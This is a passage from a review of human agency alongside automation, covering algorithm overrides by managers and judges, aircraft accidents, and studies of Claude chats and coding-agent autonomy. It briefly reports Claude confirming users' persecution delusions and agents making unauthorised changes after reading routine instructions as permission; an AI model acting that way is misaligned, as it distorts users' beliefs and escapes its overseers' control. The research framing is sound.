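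Unlike most of the experiments so far, this one covers both directions of the bidirectional hypothesis, because people changed what the machine decided and the machine then changed what other people thought. It also separates two measures of human agency. Participants kept full authority, since they could always stick to their own answer, but their judgement became less accurate. Nobody trained a second network on the answers from the last stage, so it is unknown whether the bias would keep growing from round to round. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the bias lasts once people stop using the machine.

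In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased one, which overestimated by 25 points on average, shifted their estimates by only about 2 points. But people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, saying that the accurate one had affected them more when the two had affected them equally.

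The bias can also come from ordinary software. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time after. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

### Why some people gain and others lose

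People are often advised to try a task themselves before they see the machine's answer, and several of these studies fit that advice. Pupils who could get only hints had to work out the answers and did no worse on the test, and programmers who fixed their own errors learned more about errors. Go players commit to a move during a game and can study it with a program afterwards.

But participants in the experiment with faces also answered first in every trial, and their judgement got worse. They were never shown the correct answers. In the experiment with dots, people who answered first improved with an accurate algorithm and became biased with a biased one. Answering first lets people compare their answer with the machine's and learn from the difference. Whether this improves their judgement depends on whether the machine is right and whether anything else, such as a lost game or a crashed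 program, would reveal its errors.

Trying first may not be necessary either. The two programmers who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result got the highest scores. The Norwegian doctors saw the AI's marks during the examination, presumably often before they spotted the growth themselves, and showed no clear loss of skill. None of these studies varied only the order, with some people answering before they saw the machine's answer and others after, and then tested everyone without the machine.

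People's reasons for learning probably matter too. Go professionals lose tournament games if they lack the skill, so they have a reason to ask why a program's move is better, which they can't learn from the move alone. The programmers got the same fee however much they remembered.

### When losing a skill is no loss of agency

A person who can no longer do something unaided has by definition retained less skill, but whether they have less agency overall depends on whether they will need that skill. Someone who exercises only with an instructor loses little agency in a city with many classes, but much more in a village whose only instructor is about to retire.

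People may also need a skill while the machine is running, to direct it or to notice its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz, partly because a programmer can easily correct a syntax error with AI or a web search. Forgetting how to find errors is more serious than forgetting syntax, because it leaves the programmer unable to tell whether the assistant's code works. People with AI fell furthest behind in finding errors.

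The same distinction applies to doctors. In reactions to the Polish study collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert said that some would ask "who cares if more cancer is identified", while others would answer that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. If the AI is always available and finds more than doctors used to find alone, patients gain even if doctors get worse without it. The Polish centres hadn't clearly reached that point, since doctors there found no more with AI than they had before it arrived.

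Removing the machine is therefore a suitable test for people who will sometimes have to work without it, such as a pupil who faces an exam without a chatbot or staff at a hospital whose system sometimes fails. For someone who will nearly always have the machine, a better test would leave it on, make it wrong in a few cases, and count how many of its errors the person catches, compared with someone who learned the work without it. A skill can also be worth keeping for its own sake. Professional Go players still study to improve their own play, although programs have been stronger than any of them for years.

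## Field records of people and machines overruling each other

Researchers test retained skill by taking the machine away, but at work the machine usually stays, and people and machines overrule each other with jobs, money and sometimes lives at stake. Companies and courts have records of managers and judges who overruled an algorithm, and of what happened afterwards. Accident investigators have reconstructed flights on which software acted against the pilots.

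### Managers who hire against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

The companies introduced the test at different sites at different times. Once a site had it, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This matters to the companies because they pay for several weeks of training, and half of the employees who left did so within 99 days.

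The test was evidently informative, so Hoffman and colleagues asked whether managers improved on it. They had records of about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. They counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red one and left a green or yellow one unhired. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. If two green and two yellow applicants want two jobs, a manager who hires one of each makes one of four possible exceptions, a rate of 25%. The average rate was 22%.

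Managers who made more exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner. The opposite would be expected if managers made exceptions only because they had better information. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month. Green applicants stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants roughly 12% longer. Green applicants stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

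The records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants hired after every green one had declined the job. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when this is less likely. But nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions. The comparison also doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, or that a company would do best to ban them all.

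### Judges who override a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risks of missing a court date and of being arrested again, and recommended jail until trial for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

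A simple comparison of results would mislead. A lenient judge may see more misconduct just from releasing riskier people, and nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems in three steps:

1. They gave the algorithm the same release rate as the judge. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.
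2. They estimated how many people in the algorithm's group would have missed court or got arrested. Work schedules match judges with defendants almost at random, so all the judges see similar people. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.
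3. They subtracted the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's actual one.

A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm, but prefers to release more of them, scores zero on this measure. Only a judge who ranks them differently can score above or below zero.

On average, the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested) among defendants released by judges was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Overall, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The people judges jailed therefore seem to have been less risky than those they released, though this inference is rough because the 14.7%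 estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. Releasing everyone would still have led to slightly more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cautions that 62 judges is a small sample. But differences between judges persisted. A judge whose results were one point worse than another's in the first half of their cases was likely to be about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

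Good judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others, but they seem to have made better use of facts it ignored, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant threatened a witness. To check this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated judges' decisions using only the algorithm's information. Good judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that the extra facts helped them. The other judges did worse than their imitations. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings of danger. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

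Cash bail may explain part of the weaker judges' results. The data count defendants as detained if they could not pay their bail, so a judge who set the same amount for two people may appear to have chosen to release only the richer one. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges relied more on cash bail and did worse with it.

### When a worse score is not a worse decision

Someone who overrules an algorithm and gets a worse result has not necessarily made a mistake. A manager may be right to hire a yellow applicant when that month's green ones interviewed terribly, even if the new employee leaves sooner than is usual at that site. People may also have aims that the algorithm doesn't take into account. A manager who needs help for eight busy weeks won't mind if the employee leaves after ten.

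Hoffman and colleagues tested one such aim, which was to hire faster workers even if they stayed for less time. If managers were doing this, their exceptions should have raised output per hour. The researchers found no sign of this in the quarter of the workforce with output records. They add that managers' judgement may be worth more in jobs that involve teamwork or complex tasks.

Bail is an unusually good setting for judging overrides because the law gives judges a single aim, which is to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. Judges also usually decide from a written report before the hearing, so researchers can see most of what they knew. Judges might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but the results were similar for violent arrests alone. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society,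 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. None of these checks covers crimes that never led to an arrest.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain. Afterwards they went back to following them at their usual rate, and misconduct rates had hardly changed. The judges seem to have been protecting themselves from blame rather than learning to trust the algorithm.

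An algorithm's recommendation can influence a decision without giving the judge new information, even though the judge keeps the right to decide. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results are consistent with recommendations changing how risky certain decisions are for judges, perhaps because a judge can share the blame with the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

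Managers act on behalf of a company, and judges on behalf of the public. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) notes that store managers may depart from automated orders if their incentives differ from the system's aim of minimising costs, or if they think the system is poor. An override that serves only the manager gives the manager more control and the company less. Outcome records can't settle whether such an override was a good decision, because that depends on whose goals count.

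### Experiments that block overrides

Companies can learn more by blocking some overrides at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, did this at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Every week, an algorithm sets the price of each product in each country, and managers who know that kind of clothing can lower it. Managers must offer the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it.

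One experiment covered about 33,000 products for 15 days. It included only the half of the managers' discounts that the company's software predicted would do worst. The managers involved didn't know about the experiment. The other experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products, for 13 days. The table shows what happened when the company kept the algorithm's prices for products that managers wanted to discount.

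| Outcome | Only the discounts expected to do worst | All discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 30% higher | 14% higher |
| Units sold | 65% lower | 39% lower |
| Revenue | 60% lower | 38% lower |
| Profit | 237% higher | No significant change |

The profit increase looks enormous partly because these products would otherwise have earned so little. In the larger experiment, blocking the discounts that the software ranked in the better half reduced profit. Some of the managers' overrides were therefore good and others bad, and the software's ranking roughly separated the two in advance.

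Huelden and colleagues suggest blocking only the discounts with poor forecasts. This could increase profit, but managers could then override one algorithm only when another's forecast was favorable. It would also block discounts based on a trend that a manager had spotted but that was missing from both algorithms' data. Two weeks may also be too short to judge a discount meant to clear unsold stock, since a coat that doesn't sell in March may need a bigger discount in April.

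Two experiments in the car-parts trade gave opposite results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profit by 5.77%, although they increased it for products whose sales were still growing. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants change the forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm, and profit rose by 4.92%. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in the later experiment were in their growth stage, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

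The difference may arise because merchants who adjust a forecast add what they know about demand and leave the calculation to the software, while those who override the result replace both the forecast and the calculation. No experiment has compared the two methods with the same merchants and products, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, people can gain authority over a decision while leaving some to the machine.

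Some overrides may also reflect algorithm aversion, which psychologists have found in the laboratory. Business records show what a manager did but rarely why. They also come from companies that chose to buy such tools and gave researchers access, so they may leave out companies where the tools failed.

### Software that kept pushing the nose down

Managers and judges could overrule an algorithm by ignoring it, but the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to fight software that was moving part of the plane. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

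Both aircraft had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It could tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), describes how it failed in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*:

1. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave a reading that was far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down.
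2. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with an electric switch. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still too high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.
3. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it was, so repeated commands could add up. Eventually the pilots could not hold the nose up by pulling on the control column, which moves only the elevator, a smaller surface on the stabiliser.

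The pilots' corrections therefore gave MCAS another chance to act. They could stop it by switching off the stabiliser's electric trim. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, one crew did this the day before the crash, when the same Indonesian aircraft had the same problem. That crew landed but didn't report the fault. The next crew took off without knowing about it, with a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees.

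A crew had to work out what was happening before it could use the cut-off. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators concluded the pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to this kind of malfunction. The Lion Air crew had to deal with several alarms, repeated MCAS commands and calls from air traffic control at the same time. They would have seen a message that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

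Lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA had ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure four months before the Ethiopian crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that MCAS activated four times while the engines stayed at take-off thrust. The crew found MCAS increasingly hard to oppose with the column or the electric switch, and eventually could no longer do so.

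Both crews had formal authority over the aircraft, but in practice they could use it only if they found the cause in time. Unlike people who approve a machine's choice without checking it, these pilots rejected it repeatedly and still lost control.

Boeing's redesign limits MCAS where it had failed. The software now compares both sensors, acts once per event and always leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how fast a crew completes an emergency procedure. The agency had certified the original aircraft, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The Indonesian report also blamed weak oversight by US regulators, poor crew coordination and poor maintenance (Polek, 2019, *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew*).

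MCAS acted as programmed on a false reading, but newer software can also exceed its authority by misinterpreting what people want. ABC News reported in October 2026 that, according to OpenAI, some of the company's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to make changes nobody had authorised.

### Automation that handed over control

On Air France flight 447, the automation disengaged when the crew weren't ready to take control. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, and all 228 people on board died. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes the last four and a half minutes of the flight.

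Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected that the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against raising the nose too far. The captain was resting, and one of the two copilots pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside the limits of safe flight. It then stalled: the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. Correct speed readings returned to every display within about a minute of failing. The crew never recognised the stall, so they never tried to recover from it.

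Unlike the 737 MAX crews, these pilots had full physical control. The engines responded to their commands throughout, and the control surfaces moved as directed. But the pilots did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and the cockpit gave them little help. No message clearly stated that the speed readings disagreed, and the stall warning could stop during a deep stall because the system rejected its angle readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots.

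The accident resembles the lumberjack effect, in which people who use more automation do worse when it fails. But the BEA found that the copilots had never trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The accident is therefore better evidence that they had never learned these skills than that automation had made them lose them.

A general rule that pilots should have more authority would have helped the 737 MAX crews, who needed a machine they could overrule, but not the Air France crew. That crew already had the final say and needed training and clearer information to use it. The missing protection might even have prevented their stall by limiting what they could make the aircraft do.

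### What accidents leave out

Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct an accident second by second, so these cases are strong evidence of how people can lose control. They provide little evidence of how often it happens, because nobody publishes a report on every flight where an autopilot prevents a mistake or a pilot switches off a faulty system and lands. The public knows about the crew who stopped MCAS the day before the Lion Air crash mainly because the next crew did not stop it.

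Records of ordinary flights could also change what investigators see as the cause of a crash. BEA found that crews on flights before Air France 447 had repeatedly failed to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure, so that omission alone doesn't explain why Air France 447 crashed. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to count every flight on which the airspeed readings failed, including those that landed normally, and compare what the crews did.

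## Usage records from AI assistants and agents

Companies that run AI assistants have more complete records than accident investigators do, because they store ordinary conversations as well as disastrous ones. Researchers have used records from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to study who leads in a conversation, how often a conversation might distort someone's judgement, and how much freedom programmers give a coding agent.

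Anthropic owns the data in all these studies. To protect users' privacy, it analyses chats with a tool called Clio, in which a language model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as how much is at stake. Researchers see totals and descriptions of groups of similar chats, so outsiders can't check a label against the chat it describes. The records cover only the conversation itself, so they don't include what people did with the answer, how much in control they felt or what they could have done alone.

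### Who leads in a chat

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 chats from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The Stanford University group wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on a random sample from the Claude.ai website. The sample excluded Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where people seem most likely to hand over a whole task.

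To describe who led, they used the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and others had introduced in 2025 in a study of how far AI agents could automate or support work in the US. The labelling model received roughly these definitions of its five levels:

| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI alone | The AI handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | Minimal human input | The AI needs only a little human input to do its best |
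| H3 | Equal partnership | Human and AI together do better than either alone |
| H4 | Human leads, AI assists | The AI needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | Complete human involvement | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Of the chats rated on the scale, 72% were at H4 and 18% were at H1 or H2. The AI worked largely alone most often when people wanted a slide deck (59%) or a document converted to another format (53%), and least often when they wanted medical guidance (5%) or help with faulty hardware (4%).

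Most of the level definitions are based on how much the AI needs from the person, although the levels' names suggest a scale of authority. Someone fixing a broken router with a chatbot's help has to press every button, because the chatbot can't. The AI then needs human input throughout, yet it may be choosing every step. Someone who specifies each slide of a presentation in one long message may give no further input. That chat would probably count as H2, although the person made all the important choices. The 72% is good evidence that people contributed a lot to most chats, but weaker evidence that they made the decisions.

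Chats about the same kind of task were often at different levels. Shao and colleagues conclude that people decide from one chat to the next how much control to keep. But their task categories are broad, and two requests for a spreadsheet may differ a lot in how much the AI needs to know.

The labels may also be inaccurate. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public chats, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at first matched the human labels only 56% of the time. They rewrote the questions until it matched all of them, but this doesn't show how well the questions work on chats that weren't used for the rewriting. The test chats came from WildChat, a public collection. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that it has far too many heavy users to represent typical use.

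### Stakes and unmodified use

About a third of the chats involved no task with clear stakes. The labelling model sorted the others by how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do.

| Stakes | Example | Share of chats with a task | Chats in which people substantially adapted the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for one's own team | 24% | 49% |
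| Consequential | An email to a client that needs careful wording | 44% | 60% |
| High | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 52% |

56% of these chats, or about 37% of all chats, were at least consequential. The threshold is not very high, since an email to a client can meet it.

People used the output unmodified in 21% of ephemeral chats and 13% of high-stakes ones. Shao and colleagues interpret this as people getting more involved when more is at stake, which is also what we would expect if people checked output sensibly. But high-stakes chats were nearly twice as long (12.4 turns against 6.5), and a chat counted as unmodified use only if the person asked no follow-up questions and requested no changes. Longer chats give people more chances to follow up, whatever their reasons. The measure can also overstate unmodified use, because someone who pastes an answer into a document and rewrites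 it there will seem to have used it unmodified.

People adapted the output less often in the highest-stakes chats than in consequential ones, and asked for explanations more often (21% against 11%). Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. However, high-stakes tasks were most common in legal and financial guidance, and someone asking what a contract clause means has no reason to rewrite the answer.

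Half of all chats contained some difficulty, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and in 79% of those the person tried to resolve it. These figures leave out errors that neither the person nor the labelling model noticed, so these users may only seem much more alert than the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments, who accepted most of a chatbot's hidden errors. The model also classified Claude as teaching in 67% of the chats where people wanted to learn something, though only a test without AI could show whether they learned it.

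### Chats that could distort someone's judgement

While Shao and colleagues asked who did the work, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people's judgement remained their own. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their study covers 1.5 million Claude.ai chats from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

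Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above nature, against their own values. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, and they might then submit it.

A language model first filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining chats for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. The table combines the paper's definitions with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of it.

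| What the chat could distort | What counts as severe | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgements | The person systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | The person hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

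In some severe cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for people and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. People usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I say", and rarely objected to Claude's responses.

The severe rates are rough estimates. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. For beliefs, moderate ratings were about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus had wrongly rated one in ten moderate chats as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe ratings.

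#### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues compare these chats to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what patients believe about their own health, and so could disempower them. Whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient would consider their best interests. Similarly, having Claude write a message could disempower the sender, but the message may express exactly what the sender meant.

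To identify actual harm, researchers would need to know what the person valued and what happened afterwards, and a single chat rarely reveals either. Sharma and colleagues could only look for signs of harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs involving beliefs in 0.048% of chats, signs involving actions in 0.018%, and none involving value judgements. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

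Deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment either. Sharma and colleagues point out that children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. Loss of skill counts only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who has GPS is no less empowered after forgetting how to navigate by the stars. A person who asked Claude about every decision and always got advice that suited their values would give up most of their authority without being disempowered in this sense.

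The ratings don't separate deference from disempowerment as clearly as the definition does. For actions, the severity rating depends on how much a person hands over to Claude, not on whether the results fit their values. The rates for actions therefore better indicate how often people let Claude run parts of their lives than how often they act against their own values as a result.

About 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of chats about health and under 1% of chats about software development. Part of this gap comes from the method, which counts handing over technical work as no potential, so the low rate for software doesn't show that programmers keep more decisions for themselves.

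### Higher approval and a rise over time

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats only for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied trends using more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

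Chats about the riskiest topics became more common, but this can't fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within those topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though it took several months. The people who gave ratings may also have changed. As models improved, fewer people would have had simple failures to complain about, so personal chats could have made up a growing share of the ratings even if they had not become more common overall.

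People gave a thumbs up more often to chats with moderate or severe potential for harm than to chats in general. Among chats with signs of actual harm, ratings were below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This makes sense, because people can regret a message they sent, but someone who holds a false belief doesn't know it is false.

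People may like a definite answer to a personal question, so the ratings do not show that they prefer to have their judgement distorted. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody saw a more careful answer for comparison.

High approval could still cause problems, because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models, often through a preference model that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 synthetic prompts that invited disempowering answers. Generating up to 32 answers to each prompt and keeping the one the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training on those scores would therefore probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have solved it either.

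### Coding agents that no longer ask permission

A chatbot's advice has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas a coding agent edits files and runs commands itself. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval and can interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how the use of auto-approval and interruptions varies with experience among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent stops.

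| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

In the auto-approval comparison, new users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. On Feng and colleagues' scale, turning on auto-approval moves the user from approver towards observer. Users who already approved every command without checking it give up little real authority by turning it on.

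Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies build on Claude. A person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the labelling model sometimes detected a person where there was none. In Shao's chats, people became more involved as the stakes rose, but here they were less involved as tasks became more complex. The two findings are compatible, since complex tasks need not be risky, and few people could approve every step of a job with hundreds of steps.

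#### Surrender, monitoring or selection

As people got used to the agent, auto-approval rose and interruptions nearly doubled. The rise in auto-approval could mean that people surrender control, but interruptions should have become rarer if they had simply stopped paying attention.

This shows that people have not given up control completely, but they may still be overruling the agent less than before. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance. Refusing a command also overrules the agent, but the interruption rate may not include those refusals. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing information in 32% of cases, because it was slow or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. If the 32% figure holds for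 experienced users, they interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing information in only about 3% of turns.

Anthropic prefers the explanation that people switch from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible and fits what many users say they want. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 survey of 203 users of coding agents, more than half wanted an agent's autonomy to be bounded, observable and reversible. Anthropic also argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. That may be right, since approval easily becomes a formality. But Anthropic sells the agent, and its figures show that people interrupt the agent, not whether they do so when it is making a mistake. A better test would plant errors in the agent's work and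 compare the share people catch when approving each step with the share they catch when monitoring.

The difference may also come from who keeps using the product. Anthropic published its report five months after the first of these users signed up, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted an independent agent from the start, while more cautious people used it less or stopped using it.

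Hicke and Tomlinson found this kind of selection when they followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The most active users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks than others, but they had done so from their earliest conversations. Individuals changed very little. The complexity of their messages, for example, rose by 6% to 10%, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Copilot's users as a group changed much more, mainly because newcomers had different habits.

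Selection can't fully explain auto-approval, because Claude Code asks for permission by default. Everyone who uses auto-approval must have turned it on at some point, though they may have done so on their first day. Anthropic can link sessions to accounts, so it could largely settle the question by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

More experienced users also don't always delegate more. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and got successful answers more often. According to The Decoder, the report also found that experienced users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to just give Claude an instruction in a chat, and much more likely to work through a task with it. This comparison is also between different people, so it too may reflect selection.

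### Better models or growing trust

People may also hand over more because the agent has improved, but Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product also played a part. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. That rise was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during that time. If capability alone drove the handover, turn length should have jumped with each release.

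The smoothness is weaker evidence against capability than it looks, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs any jump, and people need time to discover what a new model can do. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy only about half as much as they should have. If users respond this way, the handover would be gradual even if a model improved suddenly.

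Who uses the agent also matters. The longest turns became shorter again after mid-January, and the number of users doubled by mid-February. The models had presumably not become less capable, so most of the drop probably came from the new users or from the tasks people brought after the holidays.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Either a more capable agent or staff who had learned to give better instructions would explain both changes.

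Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. If Anthropic is right, people are limiting machine agency by leaving capabilities unused, as the bidirectional hypothesis predicts. But Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure is not directly comparable with the length of a turn. An agent that runs for 45 minutes may well finish five hours of human work, so the two figures don't show how much capability people leave unused.

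### Who makes which decisions

A later report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines decisions instead of approvals in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

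This division resembles what the air traffic researchers hoped for. But every decision counts equally in the percentages. A decision about execution, such as how a program stores customers' passwords, may matter more than several decisions about what to build.

A prompt from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions on average, compared with about five for a novice's prompt. This counts against the idea that people hand work over mainly because they can't judge it. About 15% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge. However, the model estimated people's expertise from the same transcripts, partly from whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

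In the report's sessions that produced code, there was also firm evidence of success 29% of the time for people outside software-related occupations, compared with 34% for people in them. Many of the people outside those occupations presumably couldn't have written the code alone, which would make this a large gain in what they could do, but Anthropic had no data on what they could do without the agent.

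### Logs from outside Anthropic

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford built *SWE-chat*, a public collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions. The programmers chose to publish their logs, so anyone can check the labels against the conversations. The collection includes agents from several companies, among them OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, but about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The figures on how people supervise agents use only the Claude Code data, so they don't show whether people supervise other companies' agents differently.

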